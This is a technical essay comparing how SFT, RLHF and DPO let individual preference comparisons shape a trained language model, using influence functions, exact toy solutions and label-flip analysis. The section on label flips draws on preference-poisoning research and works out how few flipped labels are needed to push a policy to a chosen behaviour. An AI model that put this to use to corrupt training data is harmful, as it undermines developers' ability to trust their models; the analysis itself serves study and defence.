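# How the choice of preference optimization algorithm changes the influence of individual training examples

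## Three ways to train on a comparison, and how influence is measured

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. A developer collects prompts, obtains two answers to each, and has a person or another language model mark the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up a preference pair, or comparison. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 public datasets, which ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs.

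Developers use such pairs in three main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model that predicts the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Some writers count DPO as a form of RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for the two-stage method, which is clearer when comparing the two.

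All three methods can start from the same file of comparisons, but they use each comparison quite differently, so how much the finished model depends on a given comparison may vary with the method. This matters in practice because labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so another labeler would have reversed the label on a fair share of pairs.

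### One pair, three routes

The InstructGPT paper includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose one answer offers five specific suggestions, another offers three platitudes, and a labeler prefers the first. The prompt is $x$, the chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner), and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (the loser). The language model is a policy, meaning that for each prompt it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters.

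In SFT the chosen answer becomes a target. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Lowering it means raising the probability of the five suggestions, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The data no longer includes the platitudes or any record of the comparison, so an answer that narrowly beat a strong rival becomes a target in exactly the same way as one that beat gibberish.

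Most SFT uses demonstrations, which are answers people wrote for the model to copy. InstructGPT's SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. SFT on the chosen answers is the version to compare with RLHF and DPO, since it uses the same data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this as a baseline, called Preferred-FT, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It did not significantly improve on the starting model at summarizing Reddit posts.

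RLHF uses the mark as evidence about a hidden score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes paired contests of any kind, each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

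The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network with its own parameters $\phi$, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Its loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the five suggestions score well above the platitudes.

In the second stage, the policy receives prompts and writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, which needed no human labels. The five suggestions and the platitudes need not appear in this stage. Our pair affects the policy only by shifting the scores of other answers, a few of which may resemble it, though most will not.

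The second stage has a brake. A policy that chases reward without limit drifts into text on which the reward model is unreliable, so the objective includes a penalty for straying from a frozen starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over answers from the policy. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

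This problem has a solution in closed form. Divide the objective by $-\beta$ and it becomes something to minimize, the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - r/\beta$. Up to a term that does not involve $\pi$, that average is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. It reaches its minimum when the two are equal, so the best policy is

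$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer, and that is why RLHF needs reinforcement learning to get near the solution.

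Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry probability, which contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the policy alone. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability that the policy gives to an answer $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference policy gives to it. Fitting the preference probability to the labels then yields the DPO loss:

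$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The quantity in the outer parentheses is the margin. This loss is identical to $\mathcal{L}_R$, except that it has the margin in place of the reward difference.

Suppose the reference policy gives the five suggestions a log-probability of −60 and the platitudes −50, since longer answers are usually less probable. Midway through training, the policy gives them −58 and −53. Relative to the reference, the chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, which gives a predicted preference of 62% for the suggestions. The platitudes are still more probable, but DPO scores how far the policy has moved from the reference on both answers. SFT uses only the chosen answer, and the PPO stage need not use either.

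For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had no ready SFT model to use as the reference policy, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, then ran DPO from there. Each pair is therefore used twice, first as a target for imitation and then as a comparison. A researcher who removes a pair only from the DPO step measures only part of its effect.

DPO and RLHF come from the same objective, and they lead to the same model if two conditions hold. The reward model and the policy must both be flexible enough to represent the right answer, an assumption that Shi and colleagues call realizability, and data and optimization must be ideal. In practice the results differ. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons from five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average over 11 benchmarks. That average doesn't show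 which pairs account for the gap, or whether any small set of them does.

A developer can combine these three methods as successive stages in training a single model. InstructGPT used SFT, then a reward model and PPO, and some of its comparisons were between answers written by earlier PPO policies. DPO normally starts from an SFT model. Current practice goes further. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a post-training course that covers developments up to 2026, describes many rounds of feedback and optimization, with DPO as one interchangeable optimizer. A pair from an early round can therefore affect which answers labelers see in a later one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that online variants of DPO also generate new answers from the current model during training, which removes one of the main differences between DPO and PPO.

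### What counts as influence

The influence of a training example is the difference between the trained model and the model that training would have produced had that example been different. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this idea into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, where they asked how a model would change if a training point were absent or had other values. For a preference pair, the three natural changes are removing it, adding it to a dataset that lacked it, and flipping its label so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one.

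These give different numbers even in the simplest case. Suppose ten labelers compare the same two answers about career enthusiasm, and eight prefer the one with five suggestions. The reward difference that best fits their votes under Bradley-Terry is $\log(8/2) = 1.39$.

| Change to the data | Votes | Reward difference | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 2 | 1.39 | – |
| Remove one vote for the suggestions | 7 to 2 | 1.25 | −0.13 |
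| Add one vote for the suggestions | 9 to 2 | 1.50 | +0.12 |
| Flip one vote for the suggestions | 7 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.54 |

The flip does four times as much damage as the removal, because it takes away a vote that was likely under the fitted model and adds one that had a probability of only 20%. A method could be robust to deleted pairs and fragile to flipped ones, or the reverse, so results about one are not interchangeable with results about the other.

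The toy case also shows how $\beta$ changes the influence of a single vote. In the closed-form solution, the odds between the two answers are the reference policy's odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. Removing one vote multiplies those odds by 0.875 when $\beta = 1$ and by 0.26 when $\beta = 0.1$. Both values of $\beta$ are in the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried. Real datasets seldom have ten votes on one pair. Other pairs also affect the odds for that pair, but only through the network's shared parameters, and the strength of that effect has to be measured.

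It can also be unclear what counts as one example. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, with each answer in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Deleting one of those 36 comparisons should matter little, because the other 35 carry most of the same information, but deleting the whole ranking would remove that information too.

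Influence can be measured as a change in the model's parameters, in the probability of a particular answer, or in general behaviour, such as refusal rates, answer length or benchmark accuracy. Parameters are the most literal choice, but a large change in them can leave every answer nearly the same, and a small one can matter a good deal. Measuring the probability of an answer shows, for instance, how much likelier the five suggestions become. A pair may have a marked effect on its own two answers and no detectable effect on general behaviour. General behaviour can also shift because many pairs push the same way, even when no single pair stands out.

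When the measured behaviour is a ranking, a small change in the scores can have a large effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) applies removal to a plain Bradley-Terry model with no neural network, the kind that public leaderboards fit to users' votes to rank language models. Dropping a very small share of the votes can change which model comes first, because a tiny shift in either of two close scores can reverse their order.

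In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this systematic. They argue that an influence score depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the example, and the training process that turns the change into a new model. They tested this on images of clothing with logistic regression, which is simple enough that they could compute exact values. The ranking of which examples matter most depended on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on which measure of behaviour they used. These differences were not estimation error, since the values were exact.

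### The influence function

Retraining a language model once for every pair is out of the question. The influence function is the standard way round it. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on one example $z$. Koh and Liang give that example a little extra weight and compute how fast the optimum moves:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

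The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. One example can move the parameters further in directions where the average loss curves less, because moving them there raises the loss on the other examples less. Multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ accounts for this.

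Removing an example is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the estimated shift in parameters is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. Adding one has the opposite sign, a version that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets out under the name "add-one-in" influence. To get the effect on some measured quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer, multiply by the gradient of $f$:

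$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$ and $\top$ marks the transpose, so that the right-hand side is a single number.

To estimate the effect of flipping a label, Koh and Liang replace the example's gradient with the difference between its gradients before and after the flip. For the logistic losses of reward models and DPO, this difference is the negative gradient of the margin, however confident the model already was. For removal, the margin's gradient is also multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the model's confidence grows.

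In the ten-vote example, the formula predicts a shift of −0.125 for the removal, and the true shift is −0.134. For the flip, it predicts −0.625, and the true shift is −0.539. The formula gives a first-order estimate, so it is more accurate for small changes than for large ones.

The derivation requires that training has reached the minimum and that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and there Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely on images of handwritten digits. Large networks do not meet them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the Hessian may have no inverse and that developers usually stop training before it converges. Computing $H^{-1}$ directly also takes a number of operations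 that grows with the cube of the parameter count, so influence estimates for language models rely on approximations.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap between influence estimates and real retraining to five sources, three of which account for most of it. First, retraining from scratch may reach a different optimum. Second, the damping term usually added to fix the Hessian acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters. Third, if the first run stopped early, much of the change on retraining comes from training for longer. The estimates do track a different quantity well, roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's other predictions near where they were. Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. That seems fair,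 but it means influence scores are safer for ranking examples than for predicting what would happen if one were deleted.

Even the ranking needs some caution. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact.

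Preference data adds a difficulty because the formula covers only one training stage at a time. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) applies it to the reward model, with $\mathcal{L}_R$ as the loss. The resulting scores measure how a comparison affects the reward model's error on held-out comparisons, not how it affects the policy. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) covers the PPO stage, but the examples there are answers the policy generated, not human comparisons. Neither paper measures a comparison's influence on the finished RLHF model. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so the same formula can estimate a comparison's influence on the policy in one step. This makes attribution easier for DPO, regardless of how large the effects are.

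*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies learners that generate their own later training data. Changing one early example changes the learner, which then collects different data, which changes it again. A calculation that holds the later data fixed misses this second effect, and Rege constructs a small example in which including it reverses the sign of the influence. In RLHF, the human comparisons are a fixed set, but everything after the reward model involves a learner generating its own training data, as does any pipeline with several rounds of feedback.

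Two training runs on identical data also produce different models by chance, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of models that training could produce, such as a change in the average or variance of some measurement. The effect of a single pair among tens of thousands may well be smaller than the random variation between runs, in which case detecting it would require many runs.

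### Kinds of evidence

Since no one method gets at the influence of a comparison in all three pipelines, the evidence comes from five directions.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solutions | Solve the training objectives mathematically | The full effect of a pair, in settings simpler than a real network |
| Gradient analysis | Compute the update that a pair causes in one training step | The strength and direction of the push at that moment, not the end result |
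| Influence estimates | Apply the influence function or a cheaper substitute to a trained model | A ranking of pairs by estimated effect on a chosen quantity |
| Corruption experiments | Flip labels or plant false pairs, then retrain | Actual changes in behaviour, mostly for groups of pairs |
| Memorization and membership tests | Check whether a model reproduces training answers, or whether an outsider can tell that a pair was in the data | Traces of single examples, even where general behaviour is unchanged |

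We should expect some disagreement among these measures, even when every study is sound. In the clothing-image experiments, Li and colleagues compared the exact effect of a single training step on each example, which gradient analysis examines, with the response that the inverse Hessian describes, which influence functions estimate. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated on a model far simpler than any language model.

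## Exact solutions: when a pair counts equally with and without a reward model

For a small enough problem, we can write down the optimal policy for each training objective. We can then measure a comparison's influence by changing it, solving the objective again and subtracting one solution from the other. This involves no approximation or random variation between runs. But the solvable problems are much simpler than training a real language model, because they have only two or three possible answers or use a model that only adjusts the weights on fixed features.

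### Ten comparisons between two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.50. Ten labelers compare the two, and their votes split five to five. Under all three methods, the best policy still gives each answer a probability of 0.50. Flipping one label from B to A gives A six votes and B four.

SFT on the chosen answers has ten targets, six copies of A and four of B. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies, so the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

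RLHF first fits a reward model. The reward difference that best fits a six-to-four split is $\log(6/4)$, or 0.41. In the closed-form solution, this difference multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. The reference odds are 1, so

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{6}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds of A from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and its probability from 0.60 to 0.98.

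DPO gives the same odds without a reward model. Its loss is lowest when the predicted preference for A equals A's share of the votes, which requires a margin of $\log(6/4)$. Since the reference odds are 1, the margin is $\beta$ times the policy's log-odds. The log-odds are therefore $\log(6/4)/\beta$, and the odds are $(6/4)^{1/\beta}$.

| Votes for A and B | SFT | RLHF and DPO, $\beta = 1$ | RLHF and DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
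|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.9998 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the first flip raises the probability by 48 percentage points and the second raises it by fewer than two. The second flip has a slightly larger effect on the log-odds (4.4 against 4.1), but by then the probability is already close to 1.

SFT matches the other two methods at $\beta = 1$ largely because the example is so simple. If the reference policy gives A a probability of only 0.20, the flip still raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 under SFT, which ignores the reference. Under RLHF and DPO, it rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The methods also differ if the reference stays uniform but we add a third answer, C, which loses to A in nine of ten further comparisons. A now has 15 of the 20 wins and B has four, so SFT makes A 3.75 times as likely as B. RLHF and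 DPO leave that ratio at 1.5, since comparisons with C give no information about how A compares with B. SFT favors an answer for having been in many comparisons, and the other two methods correct for this.

All three also agree in a more general case. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe a dataset by two distributions, $\pi_w$ for chosen answers and $\pi_l$ for rejected ones. They show that the DPO optimum is proportional to $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, this reduces to $\pi_w$, which is also the target of SFT. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are independent draws. In the ten comparisons they aren't, because the rejected answer is always the one the labeler didn't choose, so the formula would wrongly give odds of 2.25.

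### Why RLHF and DPO agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy when trained on the same finite dataset, however small it is and whichever answers it covers. The result still requires realizability, exact optimization, and a reward model and policy that can express the same set of reward functions.

The labels don't have to be right, or even consistent, for this equivalence to hold. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point for labelers who disagree about what makes a good answer. If every answer has its own separate score, the methods with and without a reward model produce the same policy on any given dataset when they use the same $\beta$.

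If two procedures, one with a reward model and one without, return the same policy for every possible dataset, they also return the same policy after someone deletes, adds or flips a pair. Every pair and every group of pairs therefore has exactly the same influence in both procedures.

DPO loses nothing by leaving out the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy, so DPO doesn't need to represent it. Swamy and colleagues point out that a separate reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any.

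Some researchers dispute the equivalence. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu et al., 2025) says that DPO does not aim at the distribution given in the original DPO paper, though in the ten-comparison example it does. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that the equivalence holds only if the reference policy is good enough for the RLHF optimum to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

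That condition can fail. In the case where the reference policy gives A a probability of only 0.20, a six-to-four majority for A at $\beta = 1$ raises that probability to only 0.27 under RLHF, so B is still more likely. The DPO optimum also gives A a probability of 0.27. Neither method makes the labelers' preferred response the more likely one, so this case gives no reason to think that a pair has more influence under one method than under the other.

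### A pair with one vote

The ten-comparison example has a simple answer because the votes are mixed. In most preference datasets, the votes on a pair of answers can't be mixed because each pair appears only once.

Suppose one labeler compares A and B and prefers A. The reward model's loss is $-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, which keeps falling as the reward difference grows. The loss is 0.13 at a difference of 2 and 0.007 at a difference of 5. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite difference minimizes it. The DPO loss has the same form, with the margin in place of the reward difference, so it has no finite optimum either. In both methods, the probability of B approaches zero.

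$\beta$ does not prevent this. A policy with $\beta = 10$ is supposed to stay close to the reference, and with the six-to-four split it does, giving A a probability of 0.51. With one unanimous vote, though, the reward difference in $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ is unlimited, and it remains unlimited after dividing by 10. Ten unanimous votes give the same result as one. SFT also puts all its probability on A, but its loss has no reference policy.

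If ten votes favor A and an eleventh goes against it, the best reward difference falls from infinity to $\log 10$, or about 2.3, so the eleventh vote has infinite influence on the reward. Its influence on the policy depends on $\beta$. The vote lowers the probability of A from 1 to 0.91 at $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.9999999999 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is a negligible change.

Real training never reaches infinity, because it stops after a limited number of steps and all pairs share the same parameters, but the tendency still seems to matter in practice. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, in which DPO's implicit rewards grow towards infinite size and often produce degenerate policies that give almost no probability even to the chosen answers. IPO, a variant of DPO, addresses this by giving the margin a finite target. Under plain RLHF or DPO, the influence of a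 lone comparison depends largely on what stops the training.

### What a label flip does to the gradient

The ten-comparison example has only one number to adjust, the log-odds between A and B. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a flip in a model with many. They study log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, describes each answer, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on those features:

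$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\psi(x,y)^{\top}\theta\big)$$

Write $\Delta\psi$ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and $m$ for the margin. The gradient of the DPO loss on the pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$. After a flip it is $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$. Because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always add up to 1, the difference is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{flipped}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{original}} = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

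Flipping the pair shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the margin or the current parameters, so the shift is the same throughout training. Deleting the pair shifts the gradient by only $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$. At a margin of 4, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.018, so a flip shifts the gradient about 56 times as much as a deletion.

An influence function extrapolates from the gradient at one set of parameters, but no extrapolation is necessary here. The shifts from several flips add up, and the new optimum is the point where the gradient of the original loss cancels their sum. For the ten comparisons, this condition gives exactly the 0.60 and 0.98 of the first example.

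Linear reward models obey a similar identity, in which the shift is $\Delta\psi$ without the factor $\beta$. Yang, Xu and Lai note that in RLHF this identity describes the reward model's parameters, and the effect on the policy still depends on the reinforcement learning that follows. For neural networks, the identity holds at any given moment, but the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients replaces $\Delta\psi$. That difference changes during training, so the shift is not constant as it is in models with fixed features.

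### Does a small beta make a flip weaker or stronger?

In the first example, with ten comparisons, cutting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 made the same flip far more powerful. The identity seems to contradict this, because a flip shifts the gradient in proportion to $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ should make the flip weak. Yang, Xu and Lai also say that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip "in gradient space".

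The gradient is only half of the calculation. As in the influence function, how far the solution moves also depends on the curvature of the loss. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds between A and B, and add up the loss over the ten comparisons. At the five-to-five optimum, the curvature is $10 \times \beta^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or $2.5\beta^2$. The flip contributes a push of $\beta$, and so the log-odds move by about

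$$\frac{\beta}{2.5\,\beta^2} = \frac{0.4}{\beta}$$

The exact figure is $0.405/\beta$. Cutting $\beta$ tenfold makes the push ten times weaker and the resistance a hundred times weaker, so the solution moves ten times as far.

Yang, Xu and Lai derive a minimum number of flips for reaching a given policy. For a fixed policy, a smaller $\beta$ lowers this minimum. The formula has $\beta$ in the denominator, but its numerator is the gradient of the original loss at that policy, which also contains $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the minimum if the gradient were held fixed instead. Starting from five votes each, one flip is enough to reach a probability of 0.98 when $\beta = 0.1$, while four flips reach only 0.90 when $\beta = 1$.

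Fitting the reward model in RLHF does not involve $\beta$. The push is 1 and the curvature is 2.5, so the reward difference moves by $1/2.5 = 0.4$. The policy stage then divides this by $\beta$, giving the same $0.4/\beta$.

An extra regularizer can overturn these results. Theoretical papers often add a term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to the DPO loss, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the reference policy's parameters, so that the loss has a unique finite optimum. This term adds $\lambda$ to the curvature regardless of $\beta$. The table shows first-order estimates of how far one flip moves the log-odds, with no regularizer and with $\lambda = 0.1$. The last column uses the usual regularizer for reward models, $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared norm of the reward weights.

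| $\beta$ | Push from the flip (DPO) | Curvature (DPO) | Shift, no regularizer | Shift in DPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Shift in RLHF, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00025 | 40 | 0.1 | 38 |

With the regularizer, the flip affects DPO most at $\beta = 0.2$, whereas its effect on RLHF has no turning point in $\beta$. For DPO below that value, the regularizer supplies most of the curvature, and a smaller $\beta$ weakens the flip's effect.

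Early stopping acts in much the same direction as the regularizer. After a few steps of plain gradient descent, a flip has changed the log-odds by roughly the push times the number of steps times the step size, and this change is proportional to $\beta$. So the theory predicts that a small $\beta$ amplifies flips in a fully trained model and may dampen them in a briefly trained one. Experiments with altered labels are needed to tell which case applies to a given training run.

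### When the models cannot express the same things

The equivalence requires a reward model and a policy with matching abilities, which is rare in practice. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Shi and colleagues analyzed what happens when the reward model, the policy, or both cannot represent their ideal targets. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimization and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

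If the policy and the reward model are both adequate, RLHF and DPO do equally well. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some problems strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, the order reverses. If both are too limited, either method can do better, unless the two models have exactly the same limitations, in which case the methods do equally well.

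These results concern the quality of the final policy, but they also have a consequence for influence. With no comparisons, both methods return the reference policy. Suppose we then add the pairs one at a time until the dataset is complete. If the two final policies differ, at least one pair must have moved them by different amounts. We can't tell from this argument which pair it was, or whether the difference comes from a few pairs or thousands.

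*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example that shows which pairs are responsible. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Changing $\theta$ can only favour the first answer at the expense of the second, or the reverse.

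Suppose that most of the data compare the first answer with the third, and that the first usually wins. DPO can fit those results only by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. The trained policy then has a lower average reward than the reference policy. This happens even with unlimited data and no labeling errors, just because one kind of comparison is common.

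Under the DPO loss, if the other two kinds of comparison are equally frequent, $\theta$ turns positive once comparisons of the first and third answers outnumber each of them by about 3.6 to 1. With equal numbers of all three kinds, $\beta\theta$ is about −0.43, which has the correct sign. With an adequate reward model and a large $\beta$, RLHF gives $\beta\theta = -0.5$ whatever the proportions are. The reward model has a separate score for each answer, so further comparisons of the first and third answers leave its scores unchanged. Under DPO, all the comparisons are fitted with the single parameter $\theta$, so adding more of one kind shifts it.

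Gopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the policy can express the true reward, the frequency of each pair of answers in the data makes no difference, because a single policy fits every pair perfectly. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest approximation it can, weighting the error on each pair by how often that pair occurs. A DPO model with limited capacity is therefore sensitive to the mix of comparisons as well as to their labels, and adding another copy of a correct comparison can harm it.

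Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect that a policy, even a modern language model, will reach its limits before a reward model of the same size does. A reward model needs to score only finished answers, but a policy writes one token at a time, so at each token it has to reflect how good the possible continuations are, which depends on the reference policy as well as on the reward. Swamy and colleagues similarly suggest that judging answers is often simpler than producing them, and that RLHF benefits because it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple scoring rule. If they are right, an odd label that fits no simple scoring rule should affect an RLHF model less than a DPO model, though this prediction is plausible rather than proven.

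Shi and colleagues also tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing reward model in place of the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, online DPO did worse than RLHF with the limited policy and better with the limited reward model. The experiments are small, and freezing layers is a rather artificial way to weaken a model, but the results show that the better method can change while the task stays the same.

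### When comparisons are scarce

Finite data can also create a gap between training with and without a reward model, even when the reward model and the policy are both adequate. This gap doesn't arise in the simplest setting, where both are linear in the same features of whole answers. Shi and colleagues note that the two then share one solution and need the same amount of data to find it.

To separate the methods, they constructed a task in which the model writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity, but a DPO policy can't, because its choice of the first token must also account for the likely reward from the second, which mixes in the remaining features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the rewards is on the order of $k \log d / n$ for the reward model and at least on the order of $d/n$ for DPO. If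 50 of 1,000 features matter, these are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constant factors.

Error and influence are different but related. If an estimate varies a lot with the particular labels in the sample, it must on average respond strongly to individual labels (the Efron–Stein inequality makes this precise). The result is therefore some evidence that a typical label affects DPO more than it affects a reward model, at least when the true reward is simple.

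This is only a hint, though, because the favourable rate holds for an estimator limited to at most $k$ features, and finding the best $k$ can mean searching a huge number of combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyze an estimator that is practical to compute, but its error bound shrinks only with the square root of $n$. Their lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, and with that much data the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's. Ordinary reward-model training also doesn't explicitly look for sparse solutions.

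Their experiments give the general idea more support. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO, and the reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

### Is DPO harder to move a long way?

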